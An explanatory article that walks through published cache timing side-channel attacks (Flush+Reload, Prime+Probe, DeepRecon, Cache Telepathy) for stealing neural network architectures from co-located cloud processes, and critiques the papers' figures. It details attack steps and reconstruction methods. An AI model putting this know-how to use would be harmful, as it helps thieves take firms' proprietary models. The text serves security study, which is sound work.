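# Stealing neural networks through cache timing, without querying them

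## What does a cache attack steal, and what does the attacker need?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Firms that build a good network often keep its details secret and charge customers to send inputs to a server and get the outputs back. Many of these servers belong to cloud companies, which run programs from several clients on one machine. Those programs share parts of the machine's hardware, including the cache, a small store of fast memory inside the processor.

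A cache timing attack exploits that sharing. It is a side-channel attack, which means it measures a by-product of a program's work, in this case time, rather than breaking into the program or reading its files. For years the usual target was cryptography. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) recovered an average of 96.7% of the bits of a program's secret key by observing it sign or decrypt a single message. Their own program ran in a separate virtual machine, one of the simulated computers into which cloud companies divide a physical one. By 2018 researchers had applied the same methods to neural networks. They call the process that runs the network the victim, the process that observes it the attacker, and the presence of both on the same physical machine co-location.

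### Architecture and weights

A small network, for example, might sort colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes using two layers. The first layer is convolutional. It slides 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, across the image in steps of two pixels, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The second layer is fully connected. It has ten neurons, one for each class, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the first layer's outputs.

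That description is the network's architecture: its layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. The numbers in it (64 filters, a filter size of three, a step or "stride" of two, ten neurons) are its hyper-parameters. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) uses "architecture" and "hyper-parameters" as synonyms, and also includes the activation function, a simple non-linear operation that follows each layer. Here "hyper-parameter" means only the numbers that give a layer its shape, though elsewhere in machine learning it often also covers training settings such as the learning rate.

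The weights are the numbers the network learned in training. Each filter in the example covers nine pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, and the whole convolutional layer has 1,728. With a border of zeros around the image, each filter produces a map of 16 by 16 values. The 64 maps hold 16,384 values in total, and each of the ten neurons in the second layer has a weight for every value, which adds 163,840 weights. The network therefore has 165,568 weights, not counting 74 additive constants. They take up about 660 kilobytes, while the architecture can be described in a few sentences.

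A working copy of a neural network requires both its architecture and its weights. The architecture alone gives an attacker only an untrained network, and without it the weights are a list of numbers with no instructions for arranging them. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that no existing work set out to steal a complete network remotely. Each attack targets some of the components.

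Cache attacks mostly target the architecture, because the architecture determines the processor's workload. Doubling the number of filters from 64 to 128 doubles the multiplications in the first layer, but changing a weight from 0.2 to 0.7 ordinarily doesn't change which instructions run or how many. In the example, the convolutional layer has roughly a hundredth as many weights as the fully connected layer, yet it needs about 442,000 multiplications, compared with 164,000. An observer who sees which routines run, and for how long, therefore learns about the shape of the layers but very little about their weights.

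A network has too many possible shapes for an attacker to realistically guess the right one. Yan and colleagues counted 352 reasonable options for one convolutional layer, allowing filter counts in multiples of 64 up to 2,048 and filter sizes from 1 to 11. Each further layer multiplies the count. VGG-16, a well-known image network, has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer, so even an attacker who knew that would face 352 to the fifth power, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. The attack aims to shrink the search space, which is the set of architectures still consistent with what the attacker has observed.

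### Caches, hits and misses

Processors compute much faster than main memory can deliver data. A cache reduces the wait by keeping copies of what the processor used recently, since programs tend to reuse the same data and instructions. When a program requests something the cache holds, called a hit, it continues almost at once. On a miss, the processor has to fetch the requested item from slower memory, and the cache keeps a copy.

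Modern processors have several levels of cache. The Intel Core i5-3470 that Yarom and Falkner used has four cores, each of which can run its own program. Each core has a private first-level cache of 64 kilobytes, half for data and half for instructions, and a private second-level cache of 256 kilobytes. The cores share a third and last level of 6 megabytes. The example network's weights would be too large for either private cache but would fit easily in the shared one.

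A cache stores memory in fixed-size blocks called lines. On this processor a line is 64 bytes, enough for sixteen weights in the common four-byte format or about a dozen machine instructions. Each line's address determines its cache set, a group of slots (twelve in this processor's last-level cache), and the line can occupy only a slot in that set. If all twelve are full, a new line replaces an older one, usually the one that has gone unused the longest.

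Operating systems prevent one process from reading another's private memory, and a process that tries to alter a shared page gets a separate copy to alter. But every program on the processor leaves lines in the last-level cache and pushes out the lines of others, and any program can time its own reads to tell whether data came from the cache or from main memory. In 100,000 measurements of each kind on the i5-3470, Yarom and Falkner found that practically all reads from the first-level cache took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead, while over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290, and none took less than 200.

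The attacker sees whether one of its own reads was fast or slow, and infers whether the victim has touched a certain place in memory since the last check. It never sees the victim's data, and a single check gives at most one bit of information. Many thousands of checks in a row give a trace, a time series of hits and misses, and all the attacks on neural networks begin from such a trace.

### Flush+Reload

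There are two standard ways to record a victim's cache activity. One of them, Flush+Reload, works only if the attacker and the victim share memory pages. Programs that use the same library usually do, because the operating system normally loads the library once and lets them all read that copy. Some systems also search memory for identical pages and merge them, which is called de-duplication. Most people build neural networks with frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are libraries that programs can share in this way. These frameworks are also open source, so anyone can look up which function carries out a convolution.

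The attacker chooses one line of that shared code and repeats three steps.

1. It evicts the line with an instruction that removes it from every level of cache on every core.
2. It waits, which gives the victim time to run.
3. It reads the line again and times the read. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime and so brought it back into the cache. A slow read means that the line had to come from main memory, and that the victim left it alone.

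Yarom and Falkner set the threshold between fast and slow reads at 120 cycles on their test machine. When the victim has fetched a line, the attacker reads it from the shared last-level cache, which takes some 22 to 39 cycles longer than the 44 cycles of a first-level read, so they could not base the threshold on first-level reads alone.

Suppose the attacker monitors two cache lines, one in the convolution routine and one in the routine for fully connected layers, while the small network from above classifies an image. Reads of the convolution line are fast for a while, and then reads of the other line become fast. The attacker now knows that the network has a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, and roughly how long each took.

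The attacker flushes and reloads one particular line, so it learns about exactly those 64 bytes, and other programs rarely disturb the result. If the victim reads the line while the attacker is reloading it, the attacker records a miss and overlooks the access. A longer wait between checks makes this overlap less likely but makes the timing less precise, since the attacker cannot tell one access from five within a single wait. Yarom and Falkner suggest monitoring code inside a loop, which the victim executes so often that the attacker is unlikely to miss the whole loop. Yan and colleagues did this when attacking neural networks, checking every 2,000 cycles. The attacker can also get false alarms because processors fetch some lines speculatively, before a program has requested them.

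### Prime+Probe

Prime+Probe requires the attacker and victim to share a cache, but not memory pages. It measures their competition for cache slots. Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015) describe its three steps as prime, idle and probe in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*.

1. The attacker fills a cache set with its own data, so that nothing of the victim's remains there.
2. It waits while the victim runs.
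3. It reads its own data again and times the reads. If they are all fast, nobody has touched the set. A slow read means that someone brought a line into the set and pushed out one of the attacker's.

Timing has the opposite meaning in Flush+Reload, where a fast reload indicates that the victim accessed the memory. The third step also refills the set, so it serves as the first step of the next round.

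*SLAC* (2026), a study of Apple's processors, describes Prime+Probe as the most widely applicable of the fine-grained cache attacks because it has no special requirements, whereas Flush+Reload needs both shared memory and a special instruction. Prime+Probe is less precise, however, because it identifies only the cache set that was accessed, and many lines of memory share each set. The last-level cache of the i5-3470 has room for 98,304 lines in 8,192 sets. On a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, more than 16,000 different lines compete for each set. The attacker can tell that something displaced its data, but not whether it was the convolution routine, another part of the victim's program, or an unrelated program.

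The processor's rule for choosing which cache line to replace adds to the noise. Prime+Probe relies on this rule to clear the victim's line out of a set, and the rule is not fully predictable. Yan and colleagues ran Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe on the same matrix multiplication and found that the victim's line could survive several rounds of priming, which produced false signals in consecutive intervals. The errors of Flush+Reload were sparse and scattered, so they were easy to filter out. Filtering the errors of Prime+Probe required knowledge of the program. The monitored routines ran in loops and recurred at regular distances, so Yan and colleagues discarded bursts of misses that were too short or came at the wrong moment. This worked well for the library OpenBLAS but failed for the special routine that Intel's library MKL uses on small matrices.

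Prime+Probe is slower, too. Checking one set of the last-level cache takes a dozen reads or more where Flush+Reload needs one.

Cache attacks also don't work on every processor. *Characterizing the Variance Envelope* (2026) reports an almost perfectly clear Prime+Probe signal on Intel and ARM processors but none on AMD's Jaguar, an older low-power design. The Jaguar's clock was precise enough to tell hits from misses, so the study attributes the failure to the layout of the caches. A result on one processor is therefore weak evidence about how an attack will perform on another.

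Published attacks on neural networks use both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. DeepRecon, the attack in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018), uses Flush+Reload because it produces less noise. DeepCache targets stand-alone programs that share no code with other programs, so it has to use Prime+Probe.

Papers disagree on how often an attacker will find shared pages. Programs on one operating system share libraries by default. Between virtual machines in a cloud, sharing depends on de-duplication, which Yan and colleagues write that most providers switch off for security reasons. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, a second attack from the DeepRecon group, nonetheless call Flush+Reload practical in a cloud of virtual machines or containers, citing the 2015 paper on last-level caches. But that paper states that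 no infrastructure cloud was known to let virtual machines share memory, and that Flush+Reload therefore fails there in practice. It uses Prime+Probe for attacks between virtual machines instead.

### Private and shared caches

Liu, Yarom and colleagues considered the last-level cache a far more realistic target than the first-level cache, because all cores share it and the attacker only needs to run on the same processor chip as the victim. The first-level cache would be better to monitor, since it is small, takes only about four cycles to access, and handles nearly all of the victim's memory accesses. But it belongs to a single core, so the attacker would have to run on the same core as the victim, and the software that assigns virtual machines to cores is unlikely to put two customers on one.

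They also explained why earlier researchers had mostly avoided it. The last-level cache is about a hundred times larger than the first-level one, so priming and probing all of it takes too long to follow a running program. Its access time is about ten times as long and its sets have more slots, so probing one set takes about ten times as long as in the first-level cache. The private caches also satisfy most of the victim's requests. If the convolution code is in the victim's first-level cache, the victim can run it repeatedly without any request reaching the level the attacker watches.

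The Intel processors that both groups attacked have an inclusive shared last-level cache, which holds a copy of everything in the private caches above it. When a line leaves the last-level cache, the processor also removes it from the private caches. An attacker who pushes a line out of the shared cache therefore forces the victim's next use of that line to go through the shared cache again. Flush+Reload relies on the same property. To deal with the cache's size, Liu, Yarom and colleagues scanned it one set at a time until they found a set whose activity had the rhythm of the computation they were looking for, then monitored only the few relevant sets.

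### Three degrees of access

Most work on stealing neural networks uses the model's outputs rather than cache timing. The attacker sends inputs to the model, collects the outputs and trains a substitute to imitate them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call these query-based attacks and measure their success partly by fidelity, meaning how closely the substitute matches the original. These attacks require query access, the ability to send chosen inputs and read the outputs.

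Cache attacks work without query access in the sense that they do not need the model's outputs. But "without query access" covers two different situations, both distinct from full query access.

In the most demanding case, the attacker sends no inputs and only records what happens in the cache while other people use the network. Hong and colleagues claim that their attack, DeepRecon, works under this restriction. They give the example of a computer whose antivirus program contains a neural network. An attacker trying to get malware past the program by trial and error would have to put many test files on the machine, and the program might notice. Their attacker is instead a browser extension that waits for the antivirus program to examine something on its own. On a busy server, the attacker hardly has to wait. According to the group's 2020 paper, the order of the network's operations does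 not depend on the input, so one complete run by any customer is enough.

Under a weaker claim, the attacker can trigger runs but ignores the answers. DeepCache assumes that the attacker can invoke the program whenever it likes and knows nothing else about the network. General accounts of cache attacks often include this step without comment. For example, *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) outlines a Prime+Probe attack in which the attacker primes the cache, sends the victim a request to make it run, and then probes the cache. An attacker who triggers runs knows when each one begins and can record as many as it wants and compare them. But it needs an account or some other means of access, and its requests appear in the operator's records.

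An attacker who trains a model to imitate the target needs full query access, including the target's outputs. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues assume the attacker has an official query interface, but their cache measurement doesn't use the answers. The answers matter only later, if the attacker goes on to train a substitute.

These distinctions affect which defences work. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) divides defences against copying by query into those that reduce the information in each answer and those that try to tell thieves from ordinary users. Reducing the information in the answers cannot stop an attacker who never reads them. Looking for suspicious users might in principle catch an attacker who triggers many runs, but not one who sends no queries.

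The attacker needs no administrator's rights and no physical access to the machine, whereas attacks that read electromagnetic emissions or tap the memory bus need hardware on site. The attacker's code must run on the same machine as the victim's, and getting it there in a real cloud is a separate problem. The attacker usually also has to know which software the victim runs. The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker and victim use the same version of the same framework, so the attacker can study the code beforehand and decide which lines to monitor. DeepCache doesn't need shared code, but it still assumes that the attacker can obtain the compiler that built the victim's program.

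### Why steal an architecture?

The attack yields an untrained network, which can still be commercially valuable because good architectures are hard to find. Designers used to develop them by hand, through many failed attempts; more recently they have also used neural architecture search, in which a computer generates and tests candidates. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues say that finding NASNet, an image network, this way took almost 40,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about four and a half years on a single chip. They report that ProxylessNAS, which came from another search, has 10% less error than the best earlier generic design and a fifth as many parameters. The thief can also train a stolen architecture on different data for a different task and still benefit from the design, whereas stolen weights are tied more closely to the task for which their owner trained them.

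The 2020 paper's comparison is an imperfect measure of the saving. Reconstructing ProxylessNAS took 12 hours of ordinary processor time, which the paper contrasts with 40,000 hours for a search from scratch, but the 40,000 hours were for NASNet, a different network. The attacker also still has to find training data and pay for the training.

The commercial loss also depends on how novel the design is, since a firm that runs an unmodified ResNet has no secret design to lose. VGG and ResNet, the usual targets in this research, have been public for years, and so have the designs that the 2020 paper reconstructs. The researchers chose published networks as stand-ins for secret ones, which lets them check their answers.

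It may still lose something, because an architecture is a useful start for other attacks. Yan and colleagues describe how it helps a thief copy a model through queries. The thief invents a set of inputs, obtains the model's answers, picks an architecture, trains it on those answers and tests the result, then repeats with another architecture if the result is poor. Each round can take hours or days, so the search is impractical with trillions of candidates but feasible with a handful. Yan and colleagues also write that the earlier privacy attacks they reviewed all require the architecture. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction* makes a weaker claim, that information about a model "empowers extraction", and points out that queries alone can reveal some architectural information. The weaker claim seems safer, because a thief can settle for a substitute with a different architecture, though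 it will imitate the original less well.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a network's training data. The attacker trains several networks with the victim's architecture, compares their responses to data they were trained on with their responses to other data, and looks for the same difference in the victim's responses. If the attacker has the wrong architecture, this comparison can be misleading.

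Knowing a network's architecture also helps an attacker fool it. An adversarial example is an input with small alterations, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. An attacker without access to the victim network's internals can craft these examples on a substitute network and hope they also fool the victim. *Mercury* (2023), which extracts architectures from an Nvidia accelerator through a side channel other than the cache, tested how much the substitute's architecture matters. For every victim model, the examples transferred better when the substitute had the victim's architecture than when it had a random one. An exact match isn't essential, though, since Hong and colleagues note in the DeepRecon paper that adversarial examples also transfer between different networks trained for the same task.

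The same paper describes a case in which knowing the architecture lets a thief obtain most of the weights. Many developers download a public network and retrain only its last few layers, leaving the other weights unchanged. A thief who recognises the public network's architecture can download the same weights, so only the retrained layers remain secret. Hong and colleagues add that a thief who has some of the training data and knows where the retraining began could estimate those layers too.

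## What can be learned from seeing which functions run?

A framework such as TensorFlow runs the same function for every convolutional layer in any network, so an attacker who can tell when that function runs can count a network's convolutional layers. DeepRecon, the 2018 attack by Hong and colleagues, does this for most of the common kinds of layer.

### One function for each kind of layer

Hong and colleagues searched the source code of TensorFlow 1.9 and chose ten functions to monitor with Flush+Reload. Eight of them correspond to parts of a network:

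- convolutional layers
- fully connected layers
- max pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch
- average pooling, which keeps the average of each patch instead
- the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero
- the softmax, which turns the last layer's scores into probabilities
- merges, which combine the outputs of two branches of the network
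- biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums

TensorFlow calls each of these functions once for every such part, so the number of calls gives the number of layers of that kind, and their order gives the order of the layers.

The remaining two functions help the attacker interpret the recording. One runs at the start of each prediction, so the attacker can cut a long trace into single runs of the network. The other runs only during training, when the framework updates a layer's weights.

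All ten functions sit in the middle of the library, below the commands that developers type and above the code written for particular hardware, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of TensorFlow's programming interfaces the victim used. However, the victim must be the only program using the framework at that moment, because a fast reload shows that some program called the function but not which one. Hong and colleagues later used this weakness as a defence by running a small decoy network next to the real one.

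### From a trace to ResNet50

VGG16 is the easier of the two networks that Hong and colleagues reconstruct in full, because its layers form a single chain. The attacker can split the trace after each pooling layer, which gives five blocks with two, two, three, three and three convolutions, followed by three fully connected layers. The 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers make up the 16 in VGG16's name. Hong and colleagues captured the whole sequence of layers without an error.

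ResNet50 consists mostly of blocks in which the input follows two branches, one through three convolutions and the other along a shortcut, and a merge then adds the results. The shortcut passes the input on unchanged in an identity block but contains a fourth convolution in a residual block, so the attacker can tell the two apart by counting the convolutions in each block.

1. It divides the trace into blocks. The DeepRecon paper describes this as counting the pooling layers, but ResNet50 has only one max pooling layer, close to its input. In the worked example every later block ends with a merge, so the merges must be what separates them.
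2. It counts the convolutions in each block. After an opening convolution, the true sequence has a residual block and two identity blocks, then a residual block and three identity blocks, then one and five, then one and two.
3. It counts the fully connected layers at the end, and finds one.

The total is 16 blocks, 53 convolutions and one fully connected layer. Anyone can identify this as ResNet50 by comparing it with published designs. The 50 in the name doesn't count the four convolutions on the shortcuts.

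Hong and colleagues' trace of ResNet50 contained a few mistakes, but they could still identify the blocks because they knew what a ResNet looks like. If a block in a ResNet seems to have two convolutions, the attacker must have missed one. In an unfamiliar network, the attacker could have missed a convolution or the designer could have chosen to use only two. A list of calls also shows where two branches merge but not where they split, so the attacker uses prior knowledge of ResNets to fill in ResNet50's shortcuts.

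### How accurate are the counts?

Hong and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop processor, Intel's i7-4600M, with the attacker and victim running on the same operating system. They tested 13 well-known image networks and compared the average counts with the true ones, first over ten randomly chosen runs and then over ten consecutive runs.

VGG19 has 62 parts of the eight monitored kinds. The averages were off by a total of 1.1 in the separate runs and 2.3 in the consecutive ones. For ResNet50, the errors were 2.3 and 2.9 out of 173. These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives averages of 2.6 for VGG19 and 3.1 for ResNet50 and doesn't explain the difference. The table is also inconsistent, since ResNet50's true counts add up to 172 rather than 173, and the deviations in the row that reports 2.9 add up to 1.9.

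Most of the table's totals match the result of averaging the counts across runs and then comparing the averages with the true counts. With this method, a run with one convolution too many cancels a run with one too few, so a single run may well contain more errors than the table suggests. This might also explain the higher numbers in the text.

An appendix gives the average counts for the other 11 networks but doesn't total the errors. Totaling them in the same way shows that VGG19 and ResNet50 were among the easier networks to attack.

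| Network | Monitored parts | Total error, separate runs | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53 | 0.2 | 4.9 max pooling layers instead of 5 |
| VGG19 | 62 | 1.1 | 0.6 merges instead of 0 |
| ResNet50 | 173 | 2.3 | 54.7 convolutions instead of 53 |
| DenseNet121 | 306 | 8.5 | 125.4 convolutions instead of 120 |
| InceptionV3 | 201 | 20.8 | 62.9 ReLUs instead of 76 |
| ResNet101 | 235 | 73.0 | 98.7 merges instead of 32 |
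| ResNet152 | 360 | 112.0 | 151.7 merges instead of 50 |

Hong and colleagues attributed their errors to chance events, such as interference from other programs or a call that coincides with a reload. They looked for a pattern in the errors over ten runs and found none.

Chance can explain the small errors at the top of the table, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones at the bottom. The attack counted about three times as many merges as there are in both ResNet101 and ResNet152, and the ten consecutive runs gave the same averages of 98.7 and 151.7. Random noise would not produce such consistent results. The monitored merge function belongs to a file of general operations that work on numbers one by one, so other steps in these two networks may run the same code. An attacker who relied on these counts would infer three times as many blocks as there are. They could probably correct for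 this by testing the function on known networks first, but the published reconstructions cover only VGG16 and ResNet50.

### Recognising a public network

A consistent error does little harm if the attacker only wants to recognise a network they have seen before. A ResNet101 that always shows about 99 merges is as easy to recognise as one that always shows 32. Hong and colleagues call this kind of recognition fingerprinting. They recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times, which gave 650 observations of eight counts each, and trained decision trees to identify the network from the counts. A decision tree classifies an observation by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether there were more than 60 ReLUs.

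They tested the trees by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had served as the test. The best tree classified all its test observations correctly, and the paper concludes that such trees "can be perfect predictors". Accuracy averaged 90.5% across the five folds. If the best tree came from one of those folds, the other four averaged about 88%. The average is the better guide for an attacker, who can't know in advance which tree will be best.

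Guessing among 13 networks would succeed less than 8% of the time, so 90.5% is still a strong result. Average accuracy was higher on easier tasks. The trees identified the right family out of five (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception or MobileNet) in 99.4% of cases and, given the family, the right member in 98.7% to 100%. The numbers of ReLUs, merges and convolutions were the most informative.

However, the test included only the 13 networks that the decision tree was trained to name. Such a tree will give one of those 13 names to any network, including one that wasn't in its training data. An attacker who suspects that the victim runs a public network can use the tree, but not to check whether that suspicion is right.

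### From a name to the weights

Recognising a public network helps the thief most when the victim's owner has built on one, because the thief can then download the weights of every layer the owner left unchanged. Building on a public network is called transfer learning, and the public network is called the teacher and the adapted one the student. Chen, Shen and colleagues describe two versions in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021). In one, the developer freezes the layers copied from the teacher and trains only the new layers on top. In the other, training also adjusts some of the copied layers.

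An attacker can use DeepRecon to learn how many layers the developer froze, but only by watching while the student model trains. The training function runs only for the layers that training changes, so the attacker uses its calls to count those layers and subtracts that number from the total.

Adjusted layers also reveal a lot, because their weights stay close to the public model's. *Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared public language models with versions that developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further for a particular task. The weights spanned a range of at least 1.74, but fine-tuning changed almost half of them by less than 0.002 and most by less than 0.01. Between models that started from different public models, less than 3% of the weights were within 0.002 of each other.

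The public weights are a very good starting point for a thief, but their small differences from the fine-tuned weights reduce accuracy when they add up over many layers. Al Rafi and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned weights in the first layers of one question-answering model with the public ones. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.1% with two layers replaced, and to 64.6% with six.

The attacker has a harder problem when two organisations have separately trained the same architecture and both published their weights. The function calls have the same counts for both versions, so the attacker learns the design but still has several possible downloads to choose from. Chen and colleagues tested this with two versions of the image network AlexNet from different publishers, and told them apart by querying the student.

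Chen and colleagues' method starts from an ordinary photograph. For each possible teacher, the attacker computes a second image that produces almost the same output from the teacher's early layers, though it may look like noise to a person. The attacker then sends both images to the student. A student that contains those layers will usually give the two images the same label, while a student of another teacher often won't. With 50 pairs for each of seven possible teachers, the method identified the right teacher for all 126 students tested. These students had frozen layers, and accuracy tended to drop as training changed more of the layers.

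That comes to 700 queries, which is fewer than most attempts to copy a model need, but the attack loses the advantage of sending none. An attacker who can't send queries can use DeepRecon to get most of the weights only if the victim froze the copied layers and the attacker can guess which published version the victim used.

### What the counts leave out

Counting function calls doesn't reveal the sizes of the layers, because a network with 64 filters in its first layer calls the same functions in the same order as one with 128. For this reason, Hong and colleagues conclude only that their victim is VGG16 in "configuration 'C' or 'D'", two published versions that have the same sequence of layers but differ in the filter size of three of them.

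If the network is well known, the attacker can look up the sizes and has at most a few versions to choose from. The sizes of a secret design can't be looked up, and the call counts reveal only its outline. Hong and colleagues mention that an attacker could find the sizes by also monitoring the library's matrix multiplications, but they left this out of DeepRecon because it works only when the main processor does the arithmetic. The weights of a secret design also stay hidden, because the function calls don't depend on them.

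DeepRecon is therefore best at identifying networks that are already public. Hong and colleagues, the group behind it, acknowledged two years later in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* that it requires knowing which family the victim network belongs to and so cannot steal a new design.

### Reconstructing a design from no known family

The 2020 attack records when each function runs as well as which one it is. Hong and colleagues explain it with a tiny PyTorch network. A convolution turns an image with three colour channels into ten maps, and batch normalisation rescales them. A depthwise convolution then applies a separate filter to each map, so it returns as many maps as it receives. Another normalisation and a ReLU follow. A shortcut carries the result of the first normalisation past these last three steps and adds it to their output.

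In the raw trace, a long-running function appears as many fast reloads in a row, so the attacker merges those that lie close together into one call. This leaves a list of six operations and their start times. The first convolution took about 2 million clock cycles and the second about 3.7 million. PyTorch uses the same function for ordinary and depthwise convolutions, so the attacker needs the timings to tell them apart.

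The attacker works backwards from this list. Most operations take one input, which must come from the previous operation. An addition or a multiplication takes two, so a second branch must have started earlier, and the attacker records every place where that branch could have started. This gives ten possible layouts even for the tiny network.

The attacker then discards the layouts that could not work. Two sets of maps can be added only if their shapes match. A shortcut that started at the original image would bring three maps to an addition that needs ten, so it would not work. But shape can't distinguish a shortcut that starts just before the first normalisation from one that starts just after it, because both would carry ten maps of the same size. To choose between layouts like these, the attacker needs some idea of how designers normally arrange their layers.

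The attacker infers the size of each convolution from how long it takes. Convolutions with more multiplications take longer, so the attacker times convolutions of many sizes in advance on similar hardware. The attacker then looks for sizes that match the victim's timings, starting at the input because each layer's output determines the next layer's input. The attacker discards any combination of sizes that ends in an output of the wrong shape, which sometimes rules out a whole layout.

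### MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU

The first real target was MalConv, a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a whole program file, up to two million of them. Its designers arrived at its unusual first stage by hand after many failed attempts. This stage takes the file as eight long rows of numbers, splits them into two halves, runs a convolution on each half, and multiplies the results together.

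Hong and colleagues found 20 layouts that fitted the trace. For the convolutions, they had measured timings for eight channel counts, ten filter sizes and nine strides. The other operations follow simple rules. For example, a multiplication leaves the shape of its inputs unchanged, and a transposition swaps two dimensions. The whole system had to turn eight rows of two million numbers into a single number, the verdict on the file. Only one of the 20 layouts met all these conditions, and it matched the real network, including the size of every layer.

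The sizes in the advance measurements were mostly powers of two and round numbers such as 100, 200 and 500. Designers favour such numbers, but an attacker would have missed a filter of size 300 without a much larger set of measurements.

ProxylessNAS-CPU, the product of an automated search, is much deeper, and the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of branches. Search programs generally build a network from a few kinds of block, so the same short sequences of operations recur in the trace. Hong and colleagues used this repetition to make the problem manageable. They counted every sequence of one to nine operations and kept the most frequent one of each length that obeyed the rules of the search. Under these rules, for instance, a normalisation always follows a convolution, and branches may not merge in the middle of a block. The longest block they found had nine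 operations and occurred eight times.

Building the network from such blocks left 180,224 candidates. The attacker narrowed these down by estimating the layers' sizes one after another, partly from a count of the matrix operations in each layer. In one depthwise convolution, it counted 143 operations. This count is close to the number of maps, which designers nearly always make even, so the layer had 142 or 144 maps. The convolution before it had to output that many maps, and the one after it had to accept them. For another layer, such constraints left only 60 combinations of channels, filter size and stride to measure. In the end one candidate remained, again with no errors in its layout or sizes.

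Hong and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack works "without knowing the architecture family". That is fair for MalConv, but for ProxylessNAS-CPU the attacker already knew the search space from which the victim's search program had drawn its designs. Hong and colleagues assumed that this was the space of MNasNet, an earlier search. That space is built around a known network, MobileNetV2. Its blocks may repeat a layer at most once more or once less than MobileNetV2 does, and their filter counts are 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as large. ProxylessNAS-CPU also began as an enlarged MobileNetV2.

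An attacker who knows the search space is thus not far from knowing the family. Hong and colleagues used only part of that knowledge. They eliminated candidates using the permitted kinds of layer, the filter sizes and strides, and the rules for blocks, but left the number of filters open. A firm with a secret design might keep its search space secret too, and without the rules for blocks, the attacker would have far more than 180,224 candidates.

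Two victims are also a small sample, and the researchers knew the right answer for both. The zero error in both cases shows that a trace can contain enough information to identify one design among many thousands. It is still unknown how often this is true for designs the attacker has never seen. In both cases the function calls gave only the outline, and the exact sizes came from timings and, for ProxylessNAS-CPU, from counting matrix operations.

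## How are layer sizes read from matrix multiplication?

To find the sizes of a network's layers, Hong and colleagues had to time convolutions of many sizes in advance and look for the ones that matched the victim's. Cache Telepathy, the attack by Yan and colleagues, works without these timings. The attacker instead observes each convolution as a library routine multiplies large matrices in pieces of a fixed size. Counting the pieces and timing the last few lets the attacker calculate the size of the matrices, and from that the size of the layer.

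The GEMM (general matrix multiplication) routine performs most of a network's arithmetic. Frameworks usually call it from a linear algebra library, such as the open-source OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL, whose programmers have tuned it to the processor's caches.

### A convolution as a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns gives a matrix of m rows and n columns. Each number in the result is a sum of k products, so the whole calculation takes m × k × n multiplications.

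A convolution can also be written as a matrix multiplication. The small network described earlier has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels. At each of 256 positions, a filter covers 27 numbers, one for each of three colours in nine pixels. The framework copies the 27 numbers from each position into one row of a matrix, which therefore has 256 rows and 27 columns. It writes the 27 weights of each filter into one column of a second matrix, which has 64 columns. The product has one row for each position and one column for each filter, and it contains the layer's entire output.

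For any convolutional layer, the three dimensions are:

- m, the number of positions, which is the width of an output map times its height
- k, the number of incoming channels times the square of the filter width
- n, the number of filters

The attacker can work out the hyper-parameters from these matrix dimensions. The number of filters is n. The filter width is the square root of k divided by the number of incoming channels. That number is the number of filters in the previous layer or, for the first layer, the number of colours in the input, which is public. In the small network, k is 27 and there are three incoming channels, which gives nine, so the filters are three pixels wide. This calculation assumes that filters are square, because a 2 by 4 filter gives the same k as a 1 by 8 filter. Yan and colleagues point out that filters in modern networks are nearly always square.

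The width of the border of zeros around a map, called padding, can be worked out from m. With a stride of one, a filter three pixels wide has 54 positions across a map 56 pixels wide. If the output is also 56 pixels wide, the map must have one pixel of padding on each side. At this stride, the output width is the input width minus the filter width, plus the total padding, plus one. The paper omits the final "plus one", which would give three pixels of total padding here instead of two.

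A pooling layer that halves the width and height of the maps divides the next layer's m by four, and so does a stride of two. The attacker can calculate the factor but can't tell which of the two caused it.

Counting the multiplications gives the number of layers, unless the server processes several inputs together as a batch, as servers often do. A convolutional layer then runs one multiplication for each input, while a fully connected layer handles the whole batch in one. The paper finds the batch size by counting how many identical multiplications occur in a row. Consecutive identical layers would look much the same, so it seems safer to take this count from a layer that doesn't repeat, such as the first.

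Activation functions are not part of GEMM. The attacker can distinguish a ReLU from a more complicated function, such as the sigmoid, by checking whether the victim uses the standard mathematics library, which the ReLU doesn't need. In practice the attacker rarely needs to make this distinction, since nearly all convolutional layers use the ReLU or a close variant.

### Blocks of a known size

Large matrices don't fit in the caches closest to the core. If the processor worked through them row by row, it would fetch the same numbers from slower memory repeatedly. OpenBLAS therefore divides the matrices into blocks and uses each block as much as possible while it is in the cache. Like most similar libraries, it follows the method from Goto and van de Geijn's *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*. This method came close to the maximum speed of many different processors.

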